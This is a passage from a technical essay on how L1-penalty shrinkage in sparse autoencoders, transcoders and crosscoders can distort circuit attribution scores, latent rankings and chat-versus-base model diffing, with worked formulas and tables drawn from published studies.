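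This calculation is for the layer where the edit takes place, but the difference there was also a good guide to the output. When Li used it to predict which pairs would pass, he was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images. His experiment can't measure shrinkage, because SAEs with the same penalty should underestimate activations by similar amounts.

No published study appears to compare all three removals on the same latents. The clamping results from Farrell and colleagues come closest, because on any given token each removal is equivalent to clamping the latent to some value. For their evolution latent, any refit that raised the activation by up to 5 would correspond to a clamp between 0 and −5, and the answer hardly changed in that range.

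## Circuit studies: attribution scores and replacement models

A circuit study scores thousands of latents, keeps those above some cut-off and maps the connections between them. Shrinkage can push a latent's score below the cut-off and shift its attribution to an error node.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues score each latent by its indirect effect. For a pair such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", this is the change in m, the model's preference for "are" over "is", when the model reads the first prompt but the latent takes its value from the second:

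IE = m(first prompt, with f_i replaced by f_i′) − m(first prompt)

Here f_i and f_i′ are the latent's activations on the two prompts. The first-order estimate uses the slope of m:

IE ≈ (∂m/∂f_i) × (f_i′ − f_i)

The main results use integrated gradients instead of the single slope. If there is only one prompt, f_i′ is set to zero, so the score estimates the effect of zero ablation.

Marks and colleagues score the error terms as nodes and hold ε fixed when they calculate the slopes. If the program recomputed ε as x − x̂ after every change, raising a latent would lower the error term by the same amount, so every latent would have a slope of zero.

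They average the scores over many prompts and apply the threshold to the absolute value. For sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees", a threshold of 0.1 left 86 nodes on Pythia-70M. They chose a high threshold to keep the diagram readable.

To test a circuit C, they set every node outside it to its average value over the dataset and measure how much of the model's performance survives:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

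M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every node set to its average. The 86-node circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21. But across four kinds of sentence, about 100 nodes were enough to explain most of Pythia's performance on average, and about 500 for Gemma-2-2B.

These results include error nodes. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes, performance fell severely. Removing the error nodes of attention and of the MLPs (the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time) did less damage.

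### Which of these SAEs had an L1 penalty

Marks and colleagues found that residual-stream error nodes were essential in both Pythia and Gemma. The Pythia SAEs were trained with an L1 penalty, but the Gemma SAEs, which were JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, were not, so the importance of these nodes is poor evidence of shrinkage. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a stronger result for Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope SAEs, where ablating the error nodes completely destroyed the circuit's performance.

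The usual figure of λ/2 doesn't apply to the Pythia SAEs, at least if they used the loss as Marks and colleagues write it. Their reconstruction loss is the length of the error, ‖x − x̂‖, and not its square. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

d_i · ε = λ‖ε‖

for every active latent. With their λ of 0.1, the error's projection onto each active direction is a tenth of the error's length. The shrinkage is therefore worse on tokens that the SAE reconstructs badly, and it no longer cancels exactly between two prompts on which the same latent is active.

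This also gives a rough estimate of how much of the error could come from shrinkage. If the active directions are perpendicular, each one accounts for 0.1², or 1%, of the squared error. The SAE on Pythia's last layer has 72 active latents per token, so shrinkage would account for 72% of its squared error. If the directions had an average cosine of 0.02, the share would be about 30%. These estimates assume ideal activations, and the trained encoders can't be very close to ideal, because one of the attention SAEs has 215 active latents, which would account for 215% of the squared error if their directions were perpendicular.

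Still, two of the paper's results suggest that the error terms contributed little. In the first, Marks and colleagues removed the circuit and kept everything else, including every error term. Removing just a few nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task. If large parts of the relevant features had been in the error terms, the model should have kept some of that performance.

The second result comes from a classifier that they trained on biographies of male professors and female nurses. They found the latents that the classifier relied on, judged by hand which were irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero (55 of 67 for Pythia, 43 of 46 for Gemma). They then tested it on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated:

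| | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| After zeroing latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| After retraining as well | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |

The gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% means it ignored gender. Zeroing worked nearly as well with the L1-trained SAEs as with the penalty-free ones. The last row is the more interesting test because the classifier was retrained on the original biased data. If the ablation had left much gender information in Pythia's error terms, the classifier could have learned to use it again, but it hardly did. However, it could also fit the biased data from profession alone, so a weak gender signal might have survived unnoticed.

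### Transcoders and cut-offs

An SAE describes the activity at one point in the model, but a circuit also has to show how latents at one point produce latents at another. This is difficult to trace through MLPs because they are highly nonlinear. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP. It has the same structure as an SAE, but is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input.

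In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. All the transcoders had ReLU encoders and an L1 penalty. The earlier derivation still holds when the MLP's output replaces x, so these transcoders should underestimate activations in the same way.

The strength of the connection from a source latent s to a target latent t in a later layer is

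f_s × (d_s · w_t)

The bracket is the match between the source's decoder direction and the target's encoder direction, w_t. It depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt. Shrinkage affects only the first factor, the source's activation. A researcher who studies only the matches, for example to see which kinds of word could activate a latent, doesn't use the underestimated activation.

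Now suppose that the researcher keeps only connections stronger than 3, and that λ/2 is 1. The weaker the source, the better its match with the target has to be, and shrinkage raises the bar most for the weakest sources:

| True strength of source | Match needed with true activation | Match needed with reported activation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 6 | 200% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 100% |
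| 5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 5% |

Lowering the threshold doesn't fix this. The researcher would have to cut it to a third of its value to readmit the weakest source, and that would also let in many unimportant connections from strong sources.

At each step, Dunefsky and colleagues keep only the sources with the largest contributions, rather than all those above a fixed cut-off, and then look for the sources of those they kept. If every activation were too low by the same percentage, this would select the same latents. Subtracting the same amount from each could still change the order, as in the earlier example where a weak but influential latent fell behind a strong one. Dropping a latent also drops its sources, because the search doesn't continue from it.

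Their graphs have no error nodes, so the contributions to a target add up to less than its real input. The difference includes everything the transcoders failed to learn as well as the magnitude lost to shrinkage, so measuring it would not be enough to diagnose shrinkage.

The paper's main case study is less vulnerable to underestimated activations than the method in general. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 37. Dunefsky and colleagues ran 100 prompts of this form, picked the transcoder latents in layer 10 whose activations varied most, and zeroed the rest. Underestimating a latent's activations by a constant doesn't change their variance if the latent stays active on every prompt, but it lowers the variance of a latent that fires on only some prompts, which could therefore rank lower.

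With fewer than 24 latents, the transcoder did better than the same number of MLP neurons. Performance dropped sharply when Dunefsky and colleagues added the 24th latent, which promoted all years about equally. Even without that latent, the transcoder never matched the original model. Shrinkage may be partly responsible, since the model was running on the transcoder's output without an error term. They didn't try rescaling the activations, so how much shrinkage contributed is unknown.

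L1-trained transcoders are still used. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same loss and connection formula to models of gene activity in cells.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller 18-layer model. They trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these latents gives a replacement model. The best replacement model for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, a set that excluded easy cases.

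To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the error terms back and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors. The replacement model then matches the original exactly on that prompt. The connection between two latents is again the source's activation times a fixed weight, but the weight now includes routes through attention. The connections into a latent, including those from error nodes, add up exactly to its input.

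The full graphs can have millions of connections, so they need pruning. Ameisen and colleagues first divide the absolute size of each connection by the total going into the same target. They then add up each node's influence on the output over all paths, and keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total. This left 55 nodes in an example where the model completes an acronym.

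Two scores measure how much of a graph the latents explain. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from latents or prompt tokens instead of error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the output without starting at an error node. (For pruned graphs, the removed nodes count as errors. Keeping 236 nodes of the acronym graph gives a completeness of 0.87, and keeping 55 gives 0.70.)

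### What bias a tanh penalty leaves

Ameisen and colleagues use a JumpReLU encoder and a penalty of λ tanh(c f) on each latent, where f is the activation multiplied by the length of the decoder vector. Unlike an L1 penalty, this levels off. Once f is large, raising it further costs almost nothing. For an isolated latent, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a shortfall of

(λc/2)(1 − tanh²(cf))

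They don't report c or λ, but Anthropic published a training recipe two months earlier with c = 4 and λ around 10. With those values, an activation of 1 would be about 0.027 too low, and an activation of 2 would be less than 0.00001 too low. In similar units, Templeton and colleagues' L1 penalty would lower both by 2.5.

The tanh penalty can instead remove weak features. Switching on a latent adds nearly the full 10 to the loss, so it reduces the total loss only if it lowers the squared error by more than 10. With ideal activations, a feature of strength 3 would therefore disappear from the code, while one of strength 4 would keep nearly its full size. A trained encoder won't follow this rule exactly, and activations below 1 could still be noticeably too low. If the cross-layer transcoders used similar settings, shrinkage should be negligible for the strong latents in these graphs, but weak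 features may be missing altogether.

In validation experiments, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of related latents and checked whether the output changed as their graphs predicted. Setting the latents to zero was often not enough, so they usually multiplied each activation by −1. One latent, which promotes words with A as the second letter, needed a factor of −5 to show a clear effect.

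Shrinkage would have to remove half of the true activation to explain the factor of −1, and five sixths to explain −5. Neither is plausible with this penalty. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. They point out that the latent needing −5 affected the output only through other latents and was alone in its group, while another group had six. So latents can need to be pushed well below zero, just as steering can need large coefficients, even with almost no shrinkage.

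### Compounding across layers

The bias would multiply from layer to layer if each reconstruction were computed only from the one before. Three successive reconstructions that each shrink the signal by 10% would then leave it at 0.9³, or about 0.73, of the correct size.

In a real model, though, the residual stream carries earlier information past each component. If the stream starts at 1 and each of three layers adds a copy of what it reads, the correct values are 2, 4 and 8. If each copy is 10% too small, the stream grows by a factor of 1.9 at each layer instead of 2 and ends at 6.86. This is 86% of the correct value, rather than the 73% that would remain if the whole stream shrank by 10% at each layer. Normalisation also changes the result. If the researcher restores the error terms, every layer reads the correct vector and the activations don't shrink from layer to layer.

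The 0.73 is thus an illustration of how a small bias could grow. No one has measured it in a circuit.

The multiplication does return in the scores for the graph, even with error nodes. If latents supply 90% of the input at each step, they explain only about 73% of the influence along a path of three steps. The results of Ameisen and colleagues fit this surprisingly well. They compare cross-layer transcoders with per-layer ones, whose latents write to a single layer and therefore form longer paths:

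| | Average path length | Completeness | Replacement | Completeness to the power of path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 2.3 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Per-layer | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The last column is calculated from the first two. The match is probably partly luck, because the path lengths and the scores are reported for different example prompts. But the calculation explains how two designs with nearly equal completeness can have such different replacement scores. The losses here come from reconstruction error in general. In an L1-trained transcoder, shrinkage would add to the loss at every step, so long paths would lose the most.

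A second kind of compounding looks like shrinkage but probably has a different cause. Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbations to the original and replacement models and compared the results. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. Over further layers, the sizes of the changes diverged badly, and more so for larger dictionaries. They suspect the cause is the frozen normalisation, which can't adjust when the vector grows or shrinks. Refitting the activations would not fix that.

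### How missing magnitude ends up in error nodes

In an attribution graph, credit that moves from a latent to an error node also becomes untraceable, because error nodes have no incoming connections. Suppose an L1-trained transcoder gives a latent half its true activation on the word "Digital". The graph would trace half of the latent's influence back to that word, and the trace for the other half would stop at an error node.

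The error node can also understate the loss, because missing contributions with opposite signs partly cancel. Suppose two latents are each one unit too low, and their weights to the target are 6 and −5. Their missing contributions are 6 and −5, which the error node combines into a single connection of size 1. Pruning and the two graph scores use the absolute sizes of connections, so they would measure an error of 1, although the absolute sizes of the missing contributions add up to 11. A small error node therefore doesn't prove that the activations are accurate.

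A large reconstruction error doesn't prove shrinkage either. The cross-layer transcoders still had reconstruction errors of about 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all of the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, probably because the transcoder was trained on little text of this kind. As a result, the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

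In an early version of their paper, Marks and colleagues noted that less of the total effect went to error nodes with SAEs they considered better, and suggested using this share as a measure of SAE quality. The measure would combine errors from shrinkage, missing features and wrong directions, so researchers could use it to rank SAEs but not to work out what to fix.

### The drawback of discontinuous encoders

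Gated and JumpReLU encoders avoid shrinkage by letting an activation jump from zero to a substantial value. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that these jumps are a problem for integrated gradients, which adds up slopes at sample points along a path, because a jump has no slope to sample.

Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 2, and a change elsewhere lowers its input from 3 to 0. Its activation also falls from 3 to 0, but integrated gradients estimate a fall of only 1. The slope is 1 while the input goes from 3 to 2 and 0 after that, so the estimate leaves out the drop of 2 at the threshold. With an ordinary ReLU, the estimate would be 3, which is correct. Replacing an L1-trained SAE with a JumpReLU one can therefore remove one cause of low scores and introduce another.

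How much this matters depends on whether the path crosses an encoder. When Marks and colleagues score nodes, they let the gradients bypass the SAE encoders and run through the original model, which has no such jumps. That should protect their node scores, including those for the JumpReLU SAEs they used on Gemma. Their scores for connections do involve the target's encoder, and these first-order estimates also miss the jump. If the input in the example fell from 3 to 1.5, the latent would switch off and lose 3, but the estimated loss would be only 1.5. Ameisen and colleagues avoid the problem by explaining each latent's input before the threshold, where the contributions add up.

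### Comparing circuits with and without shrinkage

The existing comparisons don't isolate the effect of shrinkage. Marks and colleagues find circuits with L1-trained and penalty-free SAEs, but in two different models. Dunefsky and colleagues compare transcoders with SAEs, both trained with an L1 penalty. Ameisen and colleagues compare two kinds of transcoder with each other and with neurons, and describe no L1 penalty for any of them.

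Neurons could be a useful control, because their activations can be read directly from the model without an SAE's estimate. In the experiments by Marks and colleagues, neuron circuits were far larger than circuits of SAE latents, and it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of Pythia's performance. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that neuron circuits can also be sparse. If so, researchers could check whether an L1-trained SAE leaves out influences that show up clearly among the neurons, though a latent and a neuron rarely represent the same thing.

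A more direct test would be to rebuild one of the Pythia circuits with refitted activations. Marks and colleagues have released their code, data and SAEs, so this should take fairly little work. The researcher would refit the magnitudes on both prompts of each pair and apply the 0.1 threshold again. If shrinkage matters, some latents just below the threshold should enter the circuit and the error nodes' scores should fall. If the error nodes keep almost all of their scores, they mostly contain things the SAEs never learned.

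## Rankings of latents by activation

An attribution score multiplies a latent's activation by a gradient, but many researchers skip the gradient and look only at the latents that fire most strongly. Shrinkage could lead them to the wrong latents, though how likely this is depends on whether they are ranking one latent's examples or comparing different latents.

### Sorting the examples of one latent

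Because a constant loss keeps a latent's examples in order, reading the top texts to work out what it responds to is fairly safe.

Templeton and colleagues also included weaker examples when they had Claude 3 Opus score about 1,000 examples for each of four latents, from 0 (unrelated to the latent's description) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations matched the descriptions well, but weaker ones matched less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Shrinkage can make a latent look more specific than it is, because it removes the weakest examples, which match the description worst.

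Underestimation also changes what counts as a medium-strength example. Templeton and colleagues sampled examples from evenly spaced bands between zero and the latent's maximum. Suppose each activation is underestimated by λ/2 = 1. For a latent with a true peak of 10, an example at half the reported maximum has a true strength of 5.5, or 55% of the peak. For a latent with a true peak of 2, it has a true strength of 1.5, or 75% of the peak.

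### Comparing latents on one token

The same holds for different latents on a single token, except that features weaker than λ/2 disappear. Templeton and colleagues used such a ranking to see which concepts their SAEs covered, checking whether any of the five most active latents was specifically about each concept. Claude could list every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE.

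Some boroughs had no latent in the top five, probably mainly because the SAEs never learned one for them. All three SAEs had the same L1 coefficient, but the larger ones covered more concepts, and the missing concepts tended to be rare in the training data. Shrinkage may also have kept some borough latents out of the top five.

Filters based on several prompts are more vulnerable to shrinkage. Templeton and colleagues sometimes kept only latents that were active on every prompt in a set. This filter excludes a latent if its feature is weaker than λ/2 on even one prompt. They also removed latents that were active on unrelated prompts. Shrinkage can let a latent pass this second filter when it should have fired weakly on one of those prompts and been removed.

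### Averaging over a prompt

If every latent's activation is underestimated by the same amount on each token where it fires, averaging over several tokens can change how latents rank, because the average falls more for latents that fire on many tokens than for latents that fire on few.

For example, take a prompt of ten tokens, with λ/2 again equal to 1:

| | Active tokens | True strength on each | True average | Reported average |
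|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 1 | 12 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Latent B | 7 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

B should rank first but falls well behind A. The larger corrections that Wright and Sharkey found for frequent, weak latents would widen the gap. Ranking latents by their highest activation on the prompt avoids the problem, as long as the losses are equal.

### The Kobe Bryant prompt

Correcting such errors would improve a ranking by activation, but two case studies by Templeton and colleagues suggest that the ranking would still not show which latents matter for the model's answer.

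In the first example, Claude had to continue a text in which John says he wants to be alone and the next sentence begins "John feels". The researchers zeroed each active latent in turn and measured how much Claude's preference for "sad" over "happy" changed. The latents for wanting to be alone and for sadness had the largest effects. The same two latents also had the highest attribution scores.

Several latents that fire on the start-of-sequence token ranked near the top by average activation. Among the rest, the latent for wanting to be alone still ranked first, but the next two responded to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone". Those two reflect the wording of the prompt and do little to explain how Claude gets from it to "sad".

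The second prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". To prefer "Sacramento" over "Albany", the model has to get from Bryant to California and then to its capital. The five latents with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation, the California latent 97th and the Los Angeles latent 162nd.

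Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution scores. Both rankings use the same activations, so the improvement comes entirely from the gradient used in the attribution scores. Shrinkage could explain the Lakers latent's low rank only if it had reduced that latent's activation more than those of dozens of the latents above it.

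Across the case studies, attribution scores and ablation effects had a correlation of 0.8. This is evidence that the straight-line approximation works reasonably well, but not that the activations are accurate, since both measures use them.

Both measures could miss most of a weakly active feature. If the Lakers latent had a reported activation of 1 on some token, then with a λ/2 of 2.5 its true strength would be 3.5, and zeroing it would remove only 29% of the feature. The latents missed by a ranking by activation may therefore matter even more than the ablations indicate.

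Templeton and colleagues call the Kobe Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked". When they compared "Sacramento" with some other words, the top latents were more loosely related to trivia or geography. On some other prompts, they found mostly latents that reflected the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between. The figures of three and eight out of ten are therefore illustrative, and the typical difference could be smaller.

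### What observed activations can't determine

Guo and colleagues proved that, in general, no statistic relating a latent's activation to the model's output, such as a correlation, determines what an intervention will do. Activation strength alone should be less informative than these statistics, because it ignores the output.

The simplest version of the proof needs only two prompts. Let x₁ and x₂ be their activation vectors, and let F(x) be the model's output. Pick a direction v perpendicular to x₁ − x₂ and imagine a second model with the output

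F′(x) = F(x) + t v · (x − x₁)

The added term is zero at both x₁ and x₂, so the two models give identical outputs on both prompts. But steering along v changes their outputs at rates that differ by t, which can be any number. Anyone who has only the recorded activations and outputs can't tell the models apart, so they can't know whether steering along v would raise or lower the output.

The more prompts are compared, the fewer directions there are in which they don't differ. The experiments compared at most eleven prompts at a time, and more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering vector lay outside the directions in which those prompts differed. A dataset of millions of tokens might vary in every direction, so the proof doesn't rule out learning something from a very large sample.

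Even then, a feature can correlate with the output without affecting it. Suppose two features always have equal strength and the output depends only on the second. The first feature then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect on the output.

Neither argument depends on the activations being inaccurate. Even if the feature strengths were exact, a researcher would still be calculating them from x, and the two models in the proof would still look the same.

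### Predicting the effect of an ablation

Guo and colleagues then tested four models on tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers. For each task, they used a statistical test to select latents that seemed important. They zeroed these latents one at a time and recorded how the log-probability of the correct answer changed. The results cover about 43,000 prompt-latent pairs.

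They compared two predictions of each change. One was the attribution score, calculated from the gradient on that prompt. The other came from a linear probe, a regression of the model's output on how far x points along the latent's direction at the last token. This is how often each prediction had the right sign:

| Model | SAE | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Probably L1-trained | 92% | 21% |
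| Gemma-2-2B | JumpReLU | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | JumpReLU | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Design not stated | 97% | 35% |

The paper states the design only for the two Gemma SAEs. The GPT-2 SAE was probably trained with an L1 penalty, because Joseph Bloom had released it by May 2024, when most public SAEs were still trained that way. The gap between the two predictions is about 70 percentage points for GPT-2, about 70 and 75 for the Gemma models, and just over 60 for Llama, so it is no larger for the GPT-2 SAE, which probably has shrinkage, than for the Gemma SAEs, which don't. The comparison is rough because the models also differ. Guo and colleagues planned to repeat part of their study with a second SAE for each model, but the one for GPT-2 reconstructed the activations too poorly to use.

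The probe's scores look worse than guessing partly because the probe uses only the last token, while the ablation changes every token except the first. If a latent never fires on the last token, the probe predicts no change, which counts as a wrong sign. Probes that average over the whole prompt mostly avoid this problem, but on average they still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of probe.

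### How much exact magnitudes would fix

Another experiment in the same paper better indicates how much of the problem would remain without shrinkage. Guo and colleagues used several rules to choose up to ten latents per task, zeroed each set on new prompts and measured the average change in the answer's log-probability, in standard deviations. One rule chose the set with the largest effect predicted from the gradient. Another used a rank test, which checks whether a latent tends to be more active on prompts where the model gives the correct answer a high probability.

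| Model | Effect of latents chosen by gradient | Effect of latents chosen by rank test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.17 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 | 0.03 |

The rank test depends only on the order of a latent's values across prompts, so a correction that preserves this order can't change which latents it selects. The test performed far worse than the gradient, including on both Gemma models, whose JumpReLU SAEs have no L1 penalty. Their activations aren't exact, but they lack the systematic shortfall. Together with the proof, this suggests that most of the failure would remain even if every magnitude were correct. The main problem is that activation doesn't measure influence, since some latents detect a concept without affecting what the model writes.

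The size of the gap is less certain. The gradient rule has a built-in advantage because it selects sets for a large ablation effect, which is also what the test measures. Guo and colleagues also point out that an intervention with a larger effect on the answer isn't necessarily better.

Gradients are also less useful for large changes. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether the latent with the largest gradient also had the largest steering effect per unit of push. This was true in all 28 when the pushes were small, in 16 when each push equalled the latent's maximum activation, and in 5 at five times the maximum. Choosing a latent at random would be right in about 3.

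Including the gradient also makes a ranking more sensitive to shrinkage. Shrinking every activation by the same amount can change the order of the attribution scores, even though it leaves the order of the activations unchanged. Researchers who switch from activation to attribution therefore fix the larger problem but have more reason to correct the activation magnitudes.

### A benefit of penalising magnitudes

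If shrinkage does so little harm to these rankings, it might be worth accepting to get better latents. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a penalty on magnitudes can make the most important latents far more reproducible. They measure a latent's importance by how much zeroing it damages the model's predictions, so their results concern rankings by ablation effect.

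They trained TopK SAEs on the same data from different random starting points and counted a latent as matched if its decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with that of a latent in another run. On GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

Delisle and Tan trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of x on a few tokens. These can make nearly all of the variance in x lie along one direction. A TopK SAE can represent this direction with a single latent or with several latents whose other components cancel out.

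Suppose the signal has strength 10. A single latent pointing along it needs an activation of 10 to reconstruct it. Two latents at 60 degrees to it, on opposite sides, can also reconstruct it perfectly, with an activation of 10 each. Zeroing either one leaves an error of length 10, the same as zeroing both. Each latent therefore looks very important, even though another training run might use a different pair.

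TopK training does not favour either solution, as long as both fit within the limit on active latents. An L1 penalty favours the single latent, because its activations add up to 10 instead of 20. The penalty also causes shrinkage, because it favours small activations.

When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. They also tried a wide range of penalties on Pythia-1.4B:

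| Penalty coefficient | Top 50 with a match | Active latents per token | Unexplained variance outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 64 | 22.8% |
| 0.03 | 46% | 64 | 22.7% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 63 | 22.7% |
| 1 | 98% | 62 | 23.4% |
| 3 | 100% | 50 | 27.3% |
| 10 | 98% | 8 | 53.5% |

A coefficient of 0.1 gave most of the benefit without making the reconstruction worse, so any shrinkage it caused was probably mild. Much stronger penalties added little benefit and made the reconstruction much worse.

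An experiment with Gated SAEs suggests that the penalty has to act on the magnitudes. These SAEs already have an L1 penalty on the part that decides which latents are active, but on GPT-2 only 11% of the top 50 latents had a match. Adding a penalty on the magnitudes raised this to 98%. A weaker penalty gave 89% when it adjusted only the parameters that set the magnitudes, and 10% when it adjusted only the encoder weights that both parts share.

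However, a reproducible latent isn't necessarily meaningful. In the penalised GPT-2 SAEs, 73% of the top 50 latents were still partly aligned with the dominant direction, and the total number of such latents had risen from 65 to about 1,300. The penalty made these latents reproducible across runs but didn't remove them from the ranking.

Delisle and Tan also solved the problem without a penalty, by removing the dominant direction from x before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The two Gemma-2 models hardly needed it, since their shares were already 87% and 92%. This is reassuring for the many comparisons that use Gemma-2 as a control without shrinkage, although Delisle and Tan did not use the Gemma Scope SAEs.

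Researchers who prefer the L1 penalty could train with a mild one and then refit the magnitudes with the decoder directions frozen. The matches between runs depend only on those directions, so each latent would keep its match. The refit could still change which latents rank in the top 50, because it changes how much each ablation removes.

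## Which published analyses may be distorted

An L1 penalty in the training loss is not enough to make a published result suspect. Shrinkage has little effect on which concept a latent responds to, but it can change how many latents pass a threshold. Four questions help to judge how exposed a result is. ("Dictionary" here means the latents and decoder directions learned by an SAE, a transcoder or a similar network.)

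1. Did the researchers train the dictionary with an L1 penalty? If not, its activations may still be wrong, but not because of shrinkage.
2. Does the conclusion depend on comparing magnitudes between latents, or on a cut-off? A constant loss can reorder attribution scores and push weak latents below a threshold.
3. Did the researchers keep the error term? If they dropped it, every active latent was too weak, including those the experiment wasn't about.
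4. Has anyone repeated the result with a penalty-free dictionary? If it holds up there, it doesn't depend on shrinkage. If it changes, the cause is less clear, because the new dictionary also contains different latents.

These questions identify analyses that underestimated activations could have distorted. Documenting a distortion requires correcting the magnitudes or changing the penalty and getting a different answer. Among the analyses below, this has happened only for a method of comparing two models.

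### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

AI companies usually make a chat model by fine-tuning a base model, that is, training it further. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder to find out what fine-tuning changes. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that describes both models with one set of latents. Each latent has a single activation f, calculated from both models' activation vectors, but two decoder vectors, d_base and d_chat. It adds f d_base to the reconstruction of the base model's vector and f d_chat to the reconstruction of the chat model's vector.

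These decoder vectors do not have length one, and the comparison depends on their lengths. If a latent's base vector has length zero, the latent adds nothing to the reconstruction of the base model, so its concept appears to be new in the chat model. The usual score is

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

which is 1 for a latent with no base vector, 0 for one with no chat vector and 0.5 for one with vectors of equal length. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a latent "chat-only" if its score is at least 0.9.

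Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' scores formed three clear clusters, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. They presented this as a preliminary result and could not readily interpret most of the model-specific latents.

### How a shared concept comes to look new

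The crosscoder's loss adds up the squared errors for both models and a penalty on the two decoder lengths:

‖ε_base‖² + ‖ε_chat‖² + λ Σ f_i (‖d_i,base‖ + ‖d_i,chat‖)

Suppose that a concept has the same direction in both models, with strength b in the base model and c in the chat model whenever it appears. If the latent contributes u to the first reconstruction and v to the second, the loss is

(b − u)² + (c − v)² + λ(u + v)

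The minimum is at u = b − λ/2 and v = c − λ/2, or zero where these would be negative. Both contributions fall by the same amount, so the smaller one can disappear while the larger one survives. With λ/2 = 1 and a strength of 3 in the chat model, the results are:

| Strength in base model | Learned contribution, base | Learned contribution, chat | Δ from true strengths | Δ from crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
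| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A concept that the base model represents a third as strongly as the chat model does gets the same score as one that the base model lacks. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage.

The problem arises because the penalty adds the two lengths. If it used the length of the combined vector, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²), it would shrink both contributions by the same percentage, and Δ would be correct in this example. Lindsey and colleagues considered that version but used the sum in all their experiments, because the combined version is less suited to finding model-specific latents. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) says the combined version doesn't produce them at all. The sum therefore helps a crosscoder find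 model-specific latents, but it can also exaggerate the difference between the two models.

A crosscoder can also mislabel a shared concept as chat-only without underestimating its activation. It can represent the concept with two latents, one with only a base decoder vector and one with only a chat decoder vector. This gives the same reconstructions as a single shared latent, and the same L1 penalty, because f‖d_base‖ + f‖d_chat‖ is the same whether the terms belong to one latent or two. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and the chat latent looks specific to the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this Latent Decoupling. In their L1-trained crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, so some may reflect a real difference in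 how the two models use the concept.

### Shrinking a decoder vector instead of an activation

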